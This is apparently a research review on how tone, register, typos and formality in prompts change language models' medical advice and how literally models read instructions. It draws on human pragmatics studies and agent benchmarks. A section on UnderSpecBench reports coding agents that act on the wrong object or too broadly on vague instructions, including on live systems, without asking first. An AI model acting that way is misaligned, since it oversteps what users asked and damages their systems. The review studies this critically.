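| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
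| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 |

Some figures in the last two columns are larger than the corresponding figures for all changes, so the two measures must have different bases. Readers can therefore safely compare figures only within a column.

White space, the baseline here, changed the advice on self-care by 6.4 points, almost as much as typos did. Ordinary sensitivity to altered text could therefore explain most of the effect of typos on this question. It might also explain much of the effect of uncertain language, whose margins of error overlap with those for white space on all three questions.

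Colourful language changed the advice on visits and on tests far more than white space did, and the margins of error don't overlap. The colourful messages were also 10 to 15% longer than the originals, which could explain part of the difference.

### Comparing models with human readers

A model's sensitivity to tone might be reasonable if doctors would change their advice in the same way. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked the same three questions of 36 medical students, whom they call clinicians. Three students read each of 800 case descriptions, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The descriptions included 100 original messages and rewrites of them in uncertain and colourful language.

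The students recommended self-care more often than the models did, by about 37% on average. The models almost always recommended tests or a referral and almost never recommended self-care.

The researchers conclude that tone influenced the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the rewrite:

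MI = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here *a* is the yes-or-no answer to the original, *b* is the answer to the rewrite, and the sum covers their four combinations. The researchers take a higher value to mean more stable decisions.

Mutual information is a poor measure of consistency when a model almost always gives the same answer. Suppose a model answers "no" to self-care for 97 of 100 messages and gives the same answers to the rewrites. Its mutual information is only 0.19 bits, although none of its answers changed. Now suppose that students answer "yes" to half the messages and change 15 of their 100 answers on the rewrites, about equally in each direction. Their mutual information is 0.39 bits, twice as high, although they were less consistent.

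The models' answers on self-care and tests were close to this extreme, so their low values may largely reflect how seldom they gave the rarer answer. Counting changed answers would be a fairer comparison. Another part of the study, which turned case descriptions into AI-written conversations and summaries, used such a count, and the students' answers changed about 20% more than the models' did. The study therefore leaves open whether doctors are better than models at ignoring a patient's tone, and medical students are imperfect stand-ins for doctors in any case.

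### Damage, inference or a fair reading

Typos most likely affect a model's advice by damaging information in the message. They caused no significant net shift towards or away from self-care, as one would expect if they damaged different information in different messages. If a model treated typos as a sign of a particular kind of patient, its advice would be more likely to shift in one direction.

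Hedges can change the evidence in a prompt as well as its tone. Under the MedPerturb instructions, rewrites in uncertain language should include phrases such as "kind of" and "maybe". "I think I maybe had some chest pain" is weaker evidence of chest pain than "I had chest pain", and a good doctor might treat the two differently. If a model does the same, its replies alone don't show whether it is reading the text correctly or inferring that the patient is anxious and discounting the complaint.

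On average, the models recommended less care when prompts used colourful language, although they should have recommended more if they took the wording at face value. The instructions for colourful language call for words such as "really" and "very", and someone who is "really very tired" is reporting a worse symptom than someone who is "tired".

Altered text may have led these models to advise less care for reasons unrelated to the writer. Extra white space doesn't make a patient sound dramatic, yet it shifted the advice on visits towards less care slightly more than colourful language did. Inferences about the writer could still explain the effect of colourful language, if the models treat dramatic patients as likely to exaggerate.

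*Sense and Sensitivity* found that models' accuracy fell even where the physicians' verdict stayed the same, so a reasonable interpretation of the wording can't explain every change in the models' answers. However, the result doesn't separate the effect of tone from that of gender, because both were changed.

There is also some evidence of a link with the writer's identity. Gourabathina and Gerych's team found that the advice differed between patients the models took to be men and those they took to be women. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), cited by Yun and colleagues, found that implicit markers of identity can lead to systematic differences in medical advice by race. These results fit writer inference, but the wording that leads a model to guess that a patient is a woman might instead affect the advice directly.

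The harm to the patient is much the same whether the model responds to the patient's gender or to the style of the message. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because telling a model to ignore gender will not help if it is responding to exclamation marks.

### Adapting to the writer without shortchanging them

There is a good case for adapting answers to the person who asks, because information is useful only if the reader understands it. Yun and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80 million Americans have limited health literacy. A model that gave everyone the same technical answer would serve doctors better than most patients. LikeBench gives higher scores to explanations that suit the user's background.

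Giving everyone the fullest possible answer also has drawbacks. On LikeBench, GPT-5 scored highest for adapting its explanations to users' knowledge but below Claude Sonnet 4 on length, because its replies were often too long for users who wanted short ones.

The argument for giving casual and formal questions equally substantive answers is that the medical facts don't depend on the wording. For example, the right interval before rechecking a thyroid nodule is the same however someone asks about it. People who know little about a subject are also the least able to notice an omission and ask about it. In MIRA, the prompts that suggested the least medical knowledge received the least complete answers.

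Wording is also unreliable evidence about an individual. A surgeon may type "whats the deal with thyroid lumps" on a phone between operations, and the age-guessing test showed that formal writing can mislead a model. Leaving out a warning sign could delay treatment, which is worse than wasting a few seconds of an expert's time with an unnecessary explanation.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a model can simplify its language without removing the substance. For example, it can replace "benign" with "harmless" and keep the advice about when to have the next check and which changes should prompt an earlier one.

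Xu and colleagues tried to produce this behaviour with a prompt. They instructed models to keep the medical content the same for everyone while adapting their register to the user's. They also asked for direct answers, plain explanations and concrete next steps, without empty reassurance. The prompt reduced the amount of missing information for most of the five models, by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen. Better average scores alone don't show that the gap between plain and technical questions closed, since the prompt could have improved the answers to both.

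Keeping the content the same is harder when tone may carry medical information. A patient who writes "I maybe had some chest pain" may be unsure about the symptom, or may just talk that way. The model can ask which it is, and the answer would be better evidence about the symptom than a guess about what kind of person is writing.

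## How wording can show how literally an instruction is meant

Someone who reads a formal instruction more literally than a casual one infers from the wording what kind of person wrote it, and from that how exactly the writer means their words. Research on people gives some support to each inference, but mostly for numbers, and a single study usually supports only one of the two.

### Round numbers from "Nerdy" and "Chill" speakers

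Numbers are convenient for this research because their literal meaning is easy to state. If a ticket costs $207, "The ticket costs $200" is literally false, but few listeners would object. How much error listeners accept depends on the situation and the speaker.

In *(Im)precise personae*, Beltrama and Schwarz (2024) showed 306 native English speakers cartoons of a man and a woman talking. The "Nerdy" pair had glasses, neat clothes and serious faces, while the "Chill" pair wore casual clothes and smiled. Each participant saw only one pair. The woman asked about a price, a distance or a time, and the man looked at his phone and answered with a round number, such as $200. Participants then chose which of two phones he was looking at, one that showed a number or one that lay face down.

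In half of the 24 trials, the visible number was slightly off, for example $212 instead of $200. A participant who then chose the face-down phone had evidently taken "$200" to mean exactly $200. Participants did this 49% of the time for the Nerdy speaker and 29% for the Chill one. In the other trials, the visible number either matched the spoken one or was far from it, and the type of speaker made no difference.

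The effect was strongest among participants who saw themselves as unlike the characters, and it disappeared among those who saw themselves as similar. This was mainly because people who called themselves nerdy were less strict with the Nerdy speaker.

A second article, *Social stereotypes affect imprecision resolution across different tasks* (Beltrama and Schwarz, 2024), replaced the cartoons with written descriptions, such as "studious, introverted and uptight", and added speakers with no description. In the phone task, participants interpreted numbers more precisely when the speaker was Nerdy than when the speaker had no description, and less precisely when the speaker was Chill, so each stereotype had its own effect.

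### Two conflicting truth-judgment results

Participants in the phone task work out what the speaker meant, while those in a truth-judgment task see the number on the speaker's phone and decide whether the statement is right or wrong. An earlier conference paper, *From social identity to meaning interpretation* (Beltrama and Schwarz, 2022), tested 196 people on the truth-judgment task using cartoons and found the opposite pattern. Participants rejected slightly inaccurate numbers 65% of the time from Chill speakers and 54% from Nerdy ones. The second 2024 article repeated the task with written descriptions, but found that participants were more lenient with Chill speakers.

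| Task | Speakers shown through | Result for slightly inaccurate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a phone | Cartoons | Stricter with Nerdy than with Chill speakers |
| Choose a phone | Written descriptions | Stricter with Nerdy and more lenient with Chill than with undescribed speakers |
| Right or wrong (2022) | Cartoons | Stricter with Chill than with Nerdy speakers |
| Right or wrong (2024) | Written descriptions | More lenient with Chill than with undescribed speakers, no significant difference for Nerdy ones |

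In the conference paper, Beltrama and Schwarz explain the reversal by what each answer implies about the speaker. Choosing the face-down phone doesn't criticize him, because he may well have been looking at exactly $200. Answering "wrong" accuses him of misreporting what he saw, and people may be quicker to accuse someone who looks careless. Consistent with this, the participants who felt least like the Chill characters judged them most harshly.

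The later article applies a similar idea to Nerdy speakers. Participants may have expected precision from them, which would lead to more rejections. But they may also have hesitated to blame someone who cares about accuracy, and the two tendencies could cancel out. Beltrama and Schwarz point out, however, that if people generally avoid blaming a speaker, they should reject fewer statements in the truth-judgment task than in the phone task, and they didn't.

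Neither explanation shows why the same task turned out badly for Chill speakers in 2022 and well in 2024. The most obvious difference is how participants learned about the speaker. In 2022 they saw a cartoon, which only hinted at a personality, while in 2024 they read a description that stated it. The hint was weak, since participants in 2022 expected the Nerdy characters to be only slightly more precise than the Chill ones, with average ratings of 5.2 and 4.2 on a ten-point scale. Chance is also a serious possibility, because the published figures for the 2022 difference imply a p-value of about 0.03.

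The phone task is the better comparison for instructions, because a model that receives an instruction has to work out what the writer meant and has no separate facts for judging it right or wrong. In the phone task, cartoons and written descriptions had effects in the same direction.

### From a described person to a register

In all these experiments, the speaker's sentence stayed the same and only the picture or description of the speaker changed. A language model, however, usually has the sentence but little information about the writer.

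*Context, precision, and social perception* (Beltrama, Solt and Burnett, 2022) compared how people judge speakers who describe the same trip as taking "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" or "about fifty minutes". Participants judged precise and approximate speakers differently on status and likability, and the setting, such as a court hearing or small talk on a train, changed these judgements to some extent. Earlier work by Beltrama had found that people rate speakers who use exact numbers as more intelligent and educated, but also as more pedantic and uptight, which is very close to the Nerdy stereotype.

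People therefore infer what type of person is speaking from exact wording, and they take some types of people to mean their words more exactly. These two inferences are not enough to show that formal wording leads people to read a sentence more exactly.

Numbers can be exact in casual writing ("its 212.40 lol") and approximate in formal writing ("The fee is approximately two hundred dollars"). The nearest evidence on register comes from pronunciation. Sociolinguists have linked very careful speech to nerds and relaxed speech to surfers and skaters, so formal writing may well suggest someone nerdy and casual writing someone more like a surfer or skater.

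Links between language and impressions of the speaker also don't always work in both directions. Beltrama and Schwarz cite research on grammatical agreement in which people drew conclusions about the speaker from the language, but information about the speaker did not affect how they understood the language.

The combined effect would also be smaller than the effect in either step. Suppose a reader thinks a formal message has a 70% chance of coming from a Nerdy writer and a casual one has a 30% chance, and that all other writers are Chill. Using the rates from the cartoon experiment, the reader would interpret a round number precisely 43% of the time in the formal message (0.7 × 49 + 0.3 × 29) and 35% of the time in the casual one. That is a difference of 8 percentage points, compared with 20 between Nerdy and Chill speakers.

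A direct test would put the same round number in a formal sentence and a casual one, use the two phones, and not describe the speaker. The casual sentence would have to avoid phrases such as "like, $200", because "like" makes the number approximate in either register.

### Errors as a reason to trust the exact words less

Errors in a message can affect how literally a reader should take it even if the reader has no idea what the writer is like. The **noisy-channel account** of understanding treats every message as something that may have been damaged on the way, by a bad phone line or a tired typist, for example. A reader weighs how plausible each possible message is against how likely it is to have come out in the form received:

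P(intended | received) ∝ P(intended) × P(received | intended)

Taken literally, "the mother gave the candle the daughter" means that the candle receives the daughter. Adding "to" before "the daughter" makes the sentence plausible. In three replicated experiments, *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood* found that native English speakers were more likely to interpret implausible sentences like this one as similar plausible ones when the speaker had a foreign accent.

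Some invented numbers show why it makes sense for a listener to trust the exact words less when the speaker makes more mistakes. Say the plausible meaning is 1,000 times as likely as the literal one before anyone speaks. If the speaker drops a "to" once in 10,000 such sentences, the literal meaning is about ten times as likely as the plausible one once the listener hears the sentence. If the speaker drops it once in 100, the same sentence leaves the plausible meaning about ten times as likely as the literal one.

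The same reasoning applies to typos in a prompt such as "delete teh last paragraphs fo the leter". In a clean message, the plural "paragraphs" would be good evidence that the writer meant more than one. Here the plural could easily be another typo, so the model should ask.

The noisy-channel account concerns which words the writer intended, so it does not by itself support a liberal reading, which goes beyond those words to what else the writer wants. The typos are a reason to doubt the "s" in "paragraphs", but not to think that the writer also wants the rest of the letter reworded.

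Listeners are lenient with non-native speakers about missing information as well as wrong words. "Some dogs are mammals" is true but wrongly suggests that other dogs aren't. *Sins of omission are more likely to be forgiven in non-native speakers* (Fairchild and Papafragou) found that people rated such sentences more highly when they came from a speaker with a strong Chinese accent than from one with a strong Boston accent. Four later experiments in *Pragmatics and social meaning* (Fairchild, Mathis and Papafragou) suggest a reason. Participants were more likely to think that a non-native speaker had left something out because they were unable, rather than unwilling, to say it.

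People seem to remember a non-native speaker's exact words less well. In *Less detailed representation of non-native language*, listeners were worse at noticing a changed word in a story when the storyteller wasn't a native speaker. People also rely more on context when they follow instructions from non-native speakers.

In *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, Mayn (2026) found that people may take an ambiguous message as a hint when the speaker seems competent and cooperative, but take the same message literally when the speaker seems less so. They may be less willing to look for a hidden meaning if they doubt the speaker intended one.

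These findings are compatible because a reader who distrusts a writer's choice of words has less reason to insist on an implausible literal meaning, and less reason to look for hints in the wording. A prompt with more errors therefore does not always justify a more liberal reading. For example, a model might sensibly correct an obvious slip in a badly written request without assuming that an odd choice of verb was deliberate.

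The most likely wording can produce an implausible message. Brewminate's *the unexpected benefits of getting lost in translation* describes a newspaper report that more than 30,000 pigs were floating down an Australian river. The owner had said "30 sows and pigs". "Thousand" follows "30" far more often than "sows and" does, so the reporter's guess at the words was reasonable. But 30,000 pigs in a river is so unlikely that the reporter should have checked with the owner.

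### Working through the inference

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how much a reader should learn from register. The same idea underlies a family of models of human understanding, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain with a simple game. There is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker has to pick one out with a single word. If the speaker says "blue", the word fits two objects. But someone who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits only one. In the basic model, a speaker says "blue" half the time when they mean the blue square and a third of the time when they mean the blue circle. The listener therefore concludes that there is a 60% chance that the speaker meant the square:

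(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

"Blue" is evidence for the square only because the speaker could have said something else, and would have done so more often for the circle. Similarly, a formal register is evidence of a literal meaning only if people who mean their instructions literally write formally more often than others do.

In a response to Beltrama's work, Cummins (2021), in *The components of quantity inference*, asks whether listeners might infer the speaker's identity and meaning jointly. An example with invented numbers shows how that could work for instructions. Suppose that half of all writers are "exact", meaning that they choose their words carefully, and the other half are "loose". Suppose also that:

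- 70% of exact writers and 30% of loose writers write formally.
- The literal reading is right for 95% of exact writers and 60% of loose ones.

A model receives a formal prompt. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its writer is exact is:

P(exact | formal) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

For a casual prompt, it is:

P(exact | casual) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.3

The model still doesn't know which type of writer it has, so it averages over both to find the probability that the literal reading is right:

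- After a formal prompt: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845
- After a casual prompt: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705

If the model acts literally only when the probability that an instruction is meant literally is at least 0.8, it carries out the formal instruction as written and asks what the casual one means. If it ignored register, the probability would be 0.775 for every prompt, and it would always ask. Using register therefore lets it act on formal prompts without asking, but it is wrong on 15.5% of them.

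Even after the casual prompt, the literal reading is more likely to be right than wrong. The casual wording is a reason to ask what the user meant, but it doesn't justify going beyond the literal instruction without asking.

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong action would be compared with asking a question. Acting literally is better than asking when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm of a wrong action, is less than the harm of asking. If a wrong action is five times as bad as a question, the threshold should be 0.8, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. If the model is about to delete files and a mistake would be 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the model should ask about both prompts. If a mistake would be only twice as bad, it should act on both. With these numbers, register changes the decision only when a wrong action is between about 3.4 and 6.5 times as bad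 as a question.

The result also depends heavily on how much the two groups' writing habits differ. If 55% of exact writers and 45% of loose ones wrote formally, the probabilities would be 0.793 and 0.758, and the model would ask about both prompts. No one has measured the real percentages for instructions to models, but the *SQUINKY!* ratings of formality and implied meaning suggest the groups may differ only a little.

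### When register is poor evidence

Many people write in the same register most of the time. A civil servant may write formally whether she wants her exact words followed or would welcome some initiative. A model might still learn something about her from her register, but not which of her instructions she means literally. A change from her usual register would be better evidence, if the model has seen enough of her messages to notice it. People learn about individual speakers in this way. Mayn found that listeners quickly adapted their interpretations to each speaker during an interaction.

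Haste and small keyboards make messages shorter and less tidy, but not necessarily less exact. A lawyer on a train who types "cut para 2 only" may have thought carefully about the "only". Someone who words requests imprecisely at a desk may have software that corrects every spelling mistake. In both cases, formality and errors depend more on the device than on what the writer wants.

Culture affects register too. Formal Javanese shows respect for the listener, so a formal request isn't necessarily more exact than a casual one. Beltrama and Schwarz caution that cultures value precision and punctuality differently, so the link between precise speech and a type of person may differ too. They suggest the same could be true of directness and politeness. An inference that works for American office workers could be wrong for much of the world.

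This inference assumes that the writer chose between alternatives, which people writing in a second language may not have done. Tachihara and Goldberg (2019), in *Reduced Competition Effects and Noisier Representations in a Second Language*, report five studies in which second-language speakers were less influenced than native speakers by whether there was a more conventional way to say the same thing. If a casual phrase doesn't come readily to a writer, their use of a formal one is weak evidence of anything. Many learners also know textbook English better than slang, so they could sound formal without meaning to. If they also make grammatical errors, their formality may suggest care while the errors suggest carelessness.

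Interpreting these writers' instructions leniently usually helps them, but it can go wrong when they mean something unusual. A non-native speaker who asks for a deliberately odd change to a contract may get a more ordinary one because the model treated the odd part as a mistake. The model could avoid this by asking before making the change.

Software sometimes changes a prompt's register before the model receives it. An app might take "make this shorter" from a user and send the model "Please produce a condensed version of the following document." If software made half of all casual prompts formal in the worked example, 85% of exact writers and 65% of loose ones would appear to write formally. The probability that the literal reading is right after a formal prompt would fall from 0.845 to 0.798, just below the threshold, and the model would have to ask. If software made every prompt formal,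 register would carry no information, and the probability would return to 0.775.

Software can create false precision in numbers. If a user types "within 200 miles" and an app converts it to "within 321.9 km", the extra digits don't indicate how strictly the user means the limit. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) make the related point that precise expressions stop influencing people's judgements when they doubt the speaker's cooperation, expertise or trustworthiness.

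Register is therefore most useful when a model has little other evidence of how literally to take an instruction. Often it has better evidence. Explicit words such as "only" or "exactly" are more direct, whatever the tone of the message, and the writer's purpose also matters. Beltrama and colleagues cite a study in which people who were asked for the time were less likely to round their answers if the other person needed to set a watch. A request to edit a signed contract calls for the same care, even if it begins with "hey".

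## Whether models take instructions more or less literally according to register

No published experiment seems to have given a model the same instruction in several registers and counted how often it followed the literal wording and how often it followed the writer's probable intent. Such a test might exist under another name, since researchers also call register "style" or "tone". The email study comes closest, because it varied formality and recorded what agents did. Several other studies measured how models fill gaps in an instruction or how literally they take it, but didn't compare formal with casual wording.

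### What the email agents left undone

In Chen and colleagues' email study, formal requests lowered scores on both sets of agent tasks. On one set, the share of required steps that the agents carried out fell by 10.3 percentage points with formal requests and 11.3 points with indirect ones, while the rate of wrong actions didn't change significantly. On the other set, the share of tasks in which the agent used none of its tools rose from 0.4% to 12.2% with formal requests, an increase almost as large as the whole drop in accuracy. Unwanted side effects fell from 8.9% to 4.8% of tasks.

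An agent that uses no tools might be reading the request literally, for example by answering "Yes, it could" to "I wanted to check whether Friday's meeting could move to Monday." In their instruction for formal rewrites, the researchers recommended openings such as "Could you please confirm..." and "I wanted to check...". These suit questions about emails, which the instruction mentions, but they can turn a command into a request an agent can answer without acting, so formality and indirectness changed together. An agent that replied "What time on Monday?" would also have used no tools, and the published scores don't distinguish this reply from a literal one.

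The evidence that directness is the cause is stronger than the evidence for formality. On the first set of tasks, indirect requests lowered the scores of all three models tested by 14 to 22 points. Formal requests significantly lowered the scores of only two. The third, Kimi K2.6, lost 3.5 points, which could be chance.

### Indirect requests

Indirect requests differ in how much they leave the listener to work out. *Read the Room, Read the Image* uses a scale from linguistics with four levels, and the examples here come from *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026):

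| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | Open the window. |
| Conventionally indirect | Can you open the window? |
| Strong hint | I wish we had some fresh air. |
| Mild hint | The air feels stuffy. |

Even small models seem to cope with requests phrased as "could you". In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 24 billion parameters as agents that find and move objects in a simulated household. They rewrote 226 instructions, such as "put a book in sidetable", in many ways. Rewrites that kept an action verb or an explicit request, including "could you put a book in the sidetable?", hardly changed the success rate. Among rewrites of the action, questions ("is the book in the sidetable yet?") and hints ("the sidetable is currently missing a book") caused the largest drops.

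The benchmark gives credit only for moving the book, but someone who asks whether it is there yet may just want to know, so some of these failures are reasonable literal readings of the question.

Replacing the name of the object lowered success rates more than changing the form of the request did. When "novel" replaced "book", agents based on a 7-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned on these household tasks typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Yet when given a list of objects and asked which one the new word meant, the same models chose correctly almost 80% of the time, so they often failed at the task even when they could identify the object.

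According to Anthropic's prompting guide, if a user writes "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes suggest changes without making them, even if the user wanted the edits. The guide recommends "Change this function to improve its performance." The two requests differ in their verbs as well as their politeness. Claude treats the question as a request, rather than taking "can you" literally and answering "Yes", but it takes the word "suggest" literally. "Can you change this function?" would test the effect of the question form alone.

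The guide also offers two sample instructions for the system message. One tells Claude to make changes by default and to infer the most useful action when the user's intent is unclear. The other tells it to give information and recommendations unless the user clearly asks for changes. A developer can use either one to set how liberally Claude reads requests, whatever the user's tone. How literally Claude reads requests by default may also differ between models, since Anthropic lists literal instruction following as a topic in its separate guides to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.

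### Learning how one person uses words

A model that treats register as evidence has to infer something about the writer and then act on that inference. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of how each speaker's earlier instructions had turned out, which is much stronger evidence than register.

The model builds structures from coloured blocks on a grid. An instruction might ask for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside them, without naming a colour. The natural guess is blue. There are two speakers:

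- Pragmatic Pia leaves out a colour or number only when the natural guess is right.
- Literal Lisa also leaves them out when the natural guess is wrong, although everything she does state is accurate.

Lisa is "literal" only in the sense that a builder can rely on what she says and nothing more. She doesn't specify the colour, so a cautious builder would ask.

Each speaker gives 20 instructions, and 12 of them have a gap. The natural guess is right for all 12 of Pia's gaps but only 4 of Lisa's. After every attempt, the model receives the structure the speaker wanted, so it can learn how the two speakers differ.

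In the first experiment, models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. In the second, they could ask one question per instruction and always got a correct answer. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points on average. Asking earns 5 if the model then builds correctly, so it is better when *p* is below 0.75. Since *p* is 1 for Pia's gaps and 1/3 for Lisa's, a model that had learned both speakers' habits would ask Pia nothing and ask Lisa about every gap.

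| Measure | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural guess with Pia | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Natural guess with Lisa | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Drop in confidence with Lisa | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Questions to Pia | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.50 |
| Questions to Lisa | 0.00 | 12.00 | 9.50 |
| Accuracy when allowed to ask | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |

The first three rows come from the first experiment and cover only instructions with gaps. The last three come from the second.

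None of the models used what it had learned about the speakers to decide sensibly when to ask questions. GPT-5.1 lowered its confidence most with Lisa, yet it never asked her anything. A builder who always made the natural guess without error would get 80% of the structures right, so GPT-5.1 gained nothing from being able to ask. Gemini asked about nearly every gap in the instructions, regardless of the speaker. Claude asked Lisa only one more question than it asked Pia.

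People did somewhat better. In an earlier study with the same instructions, their confidence fell more with Lisa than any model's did. Half of the 80 participants asked at least one question, and this half asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. The comparison with the models is rough because these percentages exclude the people who never asked, and participants received neither answers nor points for asking. The models' averages for questions also appear to come from only four sessions each.

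Pia and Lisa didn't differ in formality or politeness, so the experiment doesn't test register. But it gives a reason to doubt that models use register well. After Lisa's gaps had misled them several times, the models had far better evidence than a casual tone could provide, yet they hardly changed their questions. This isn't conclusive, because training could make a model respond to casual wording directly, without reasoning about who wrote it.

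When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers afterwards, all the models' answers correctly described Pia as easier to follow but incorrectly described Lisa as leaving things out more often. Asking a model how it interprets different writers is therefore a poor substitute for observing how it responds to them.

### Round numbers

People usually take "$50" as approximate and "$51" as exact. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) tests whether GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro do the same. In one scene, Daniel buys an electric kettle and tells a friend, "It cost $47." The model then gives the probability that the kettle cost $50. The paper covers many combinations of stated and actual prices for a kettle, a watch and a laptop, and compares the models' replies with people's answers from a 2014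 study.

The score for each stated price was the probability of exactly that price minus the probability of other prices within $3, so a higher score means a more exact reading. People read sharp numbers such as $51 slightly more exactly than round ones. The models read round numbers more exactly, by a large margin.

Lack of knowledge about prices doesn't explain this. The models' estimates of what such items cost correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, but their interpretations of what Daniel said correlated at only 0.37 to 0.53. Adding a worked example of reasoning about the speaker's aims and typical prices to the prompt raised the correlations for interpretations to between 0.56 and 0.60.

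The way the researchers asked may be part of the problem. A model that treats round prices as common might rate $50 as fairly likely even after Daniel says "$51", which would make its interpretation of "$51" look less exact. All three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

People who hear "$200" start from a loose reading and tighten it if the speaker seems exact. If the finding holds for current models, they already read "$200" exactly, so they have little room to tighten that reading for a formal writer, though they could still loosen it for a casual one. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary the speaker, so their results don't show whether models would loosen it.

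### Capitals, commands and statements

Writers often use capitals to show that they mean an instruction strictly. Anthropic's guide warns that with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a system message containing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." may now make the model use the tool too often. The guide recommends "Use this tool when..." instead.

Both versions give the same condition after "when", so a strictly literal reader would use the tool in the same cases. A model that uses it in more cases when the instruction is emphatic is either reading the condition too broadly or favouring the tool regardless of it, so emphasis here makes the model follow the exact words less closely.

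This advice concerns prompts that developers wrote for older models that used tools too rarely, and Anthropic publishes no counts to support it. Anthropic still uses capitals in one of its own sample prompts, which includes "DO NOT use ordered lists".

The guide also recommends giving a reason instead of an emphatic ban. In place of "NEVER use ellipses", it suggests explaining that text-to-speech software will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. Anthropic says Claude can generalize from such an explanation. For instance, a model given this reason might also leave out other symbols the software can't pronounce, which would be a less literal reading based on the writer's purpose rather than their tone.

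Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, compared commands ("NEVER use X") with statements ("X: disabled"). These differ in grammar and could both appear in a formal document, though Mason calls the difference one of register. He divided the system message of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into 56 blocks and had it translated into Mandarin, French and Spanish. He then sent four models 22 test messages, each testing whether the model followed a particular block, with three trials per test.

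On one block about which tools to avoid when saving code, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.00 in English and 0.00 in Mandarin. After Mason rewrote the block as a list of statements, such as "Disabled: TodoWrite, Task tools", the variance between languages fell by 81% on average across the four models (p = 0.045).

That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. Mason ranked the change for the rewritten block against the changes for 21 blocks he hadn't rewritten. The largest of 22 changes gets a p-value of 1/22, or 0.045, which is the lowest the test could give. Most of the effect came from Haiku, whose Mandarin score rose from 0.00 to 1.00. The paper also gives conflicting Mandarin scores for Gemini Flash 2.0 with the original block, 1.00 in one passage and 0.00 in another.

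The rewrite changed the grammar and also replaced a chain of conditions with a list. The clearer layout may have helped Haiku more than the switch from commands to statements did. Elsewhere in the paper, Mason counts "Do X" as a declarative instruction, although it is a command.

Mason also tested whether instructions interfere with one another. With the Spanish version, removing pairs of blocks raised Haiku's average score by 0.010, which suggests the instructions had been interfering. After he rewrote three commands as statements, removing pairs lowered the score by 0.055. He concludes that stacked commands interfere with one another in Spanish but support one another in English.

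This hypothesis is worth testing, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one model and one system message, and Mason didn't test whether the English and Spanish patterns differ significantly. He didn't have native speakers check the machine translation, and for some test messages the tested model graded its own replies. One original instruction ordered the model to use a tool proactively, but its rewrite begins with a statement that the tool is available, so the instruction may have become weaker as well as less commanding.

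The scores measure whether a model followed an instruction. They don't show whether it read the instruction narrowly or broadly when it did.

### What agents do when the target is unclear

An instruction such as "delete the old one" is ambiguous when there are several old ones, so an agent that takes it literally has to ask which one to delete. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents guess instead.

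The UnderSpecBench benchmark has 69 families of tasks from DevOps, which combines developing and running software. Typical tasks are deleting stale copies of code and restarting a service. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how clearly they identify the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The files, tools and correct action stay the same. A program compares the state of the system before and after each run, so it can detect a change to the wrong object even if the agent reports success.

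The researchers ran five combinations of a model and the software that connects it to tools, with no human approval of individual actions. This table compares the clearest and vaguest targets, pooled over all five:

| Outcome | Clearest target | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted, % of all runs | 70.9 | 59.5 |
| Correct action and nothing more, % of runs where it acted | 67.9 | 8.6 |
| Wrong object, % of runs where it acted | 9.6 | 75.1 |
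| Action too broad, % of runs where it acted | 31.4 | 87.0 |

The last two outcomes can occur in the same run. When the target became vague, the agents acted only a little less often, but in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination, they chose a wrong object or acted too broadly. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this range as a share of all runs, for which the correct range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

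The agents acted about as often when a mistake would spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). According to the earlier calculation about exact and loose writers, a reader should need more certainty before acting when a mistake is more harmful. These agents showed no sign of that, so even a correct inference from register might not make them more careful.

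UnderSpecBench doesn't vary register, since Ji and colleagues made the versions by swapping phrases in a fixed template. Its results still help in planning a test of register, because they show how much other factors affect whether a model asks a clarifying question. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked one in 38% to 45% of runs, and DeepSeek V4 in 1.7%. The same OpenAI model asked one in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own software and in 10.5% with another company's. An experimenter who compared formal prompts in one product with casual prompts in another could easily mistake a difference between the products for an effect of register.

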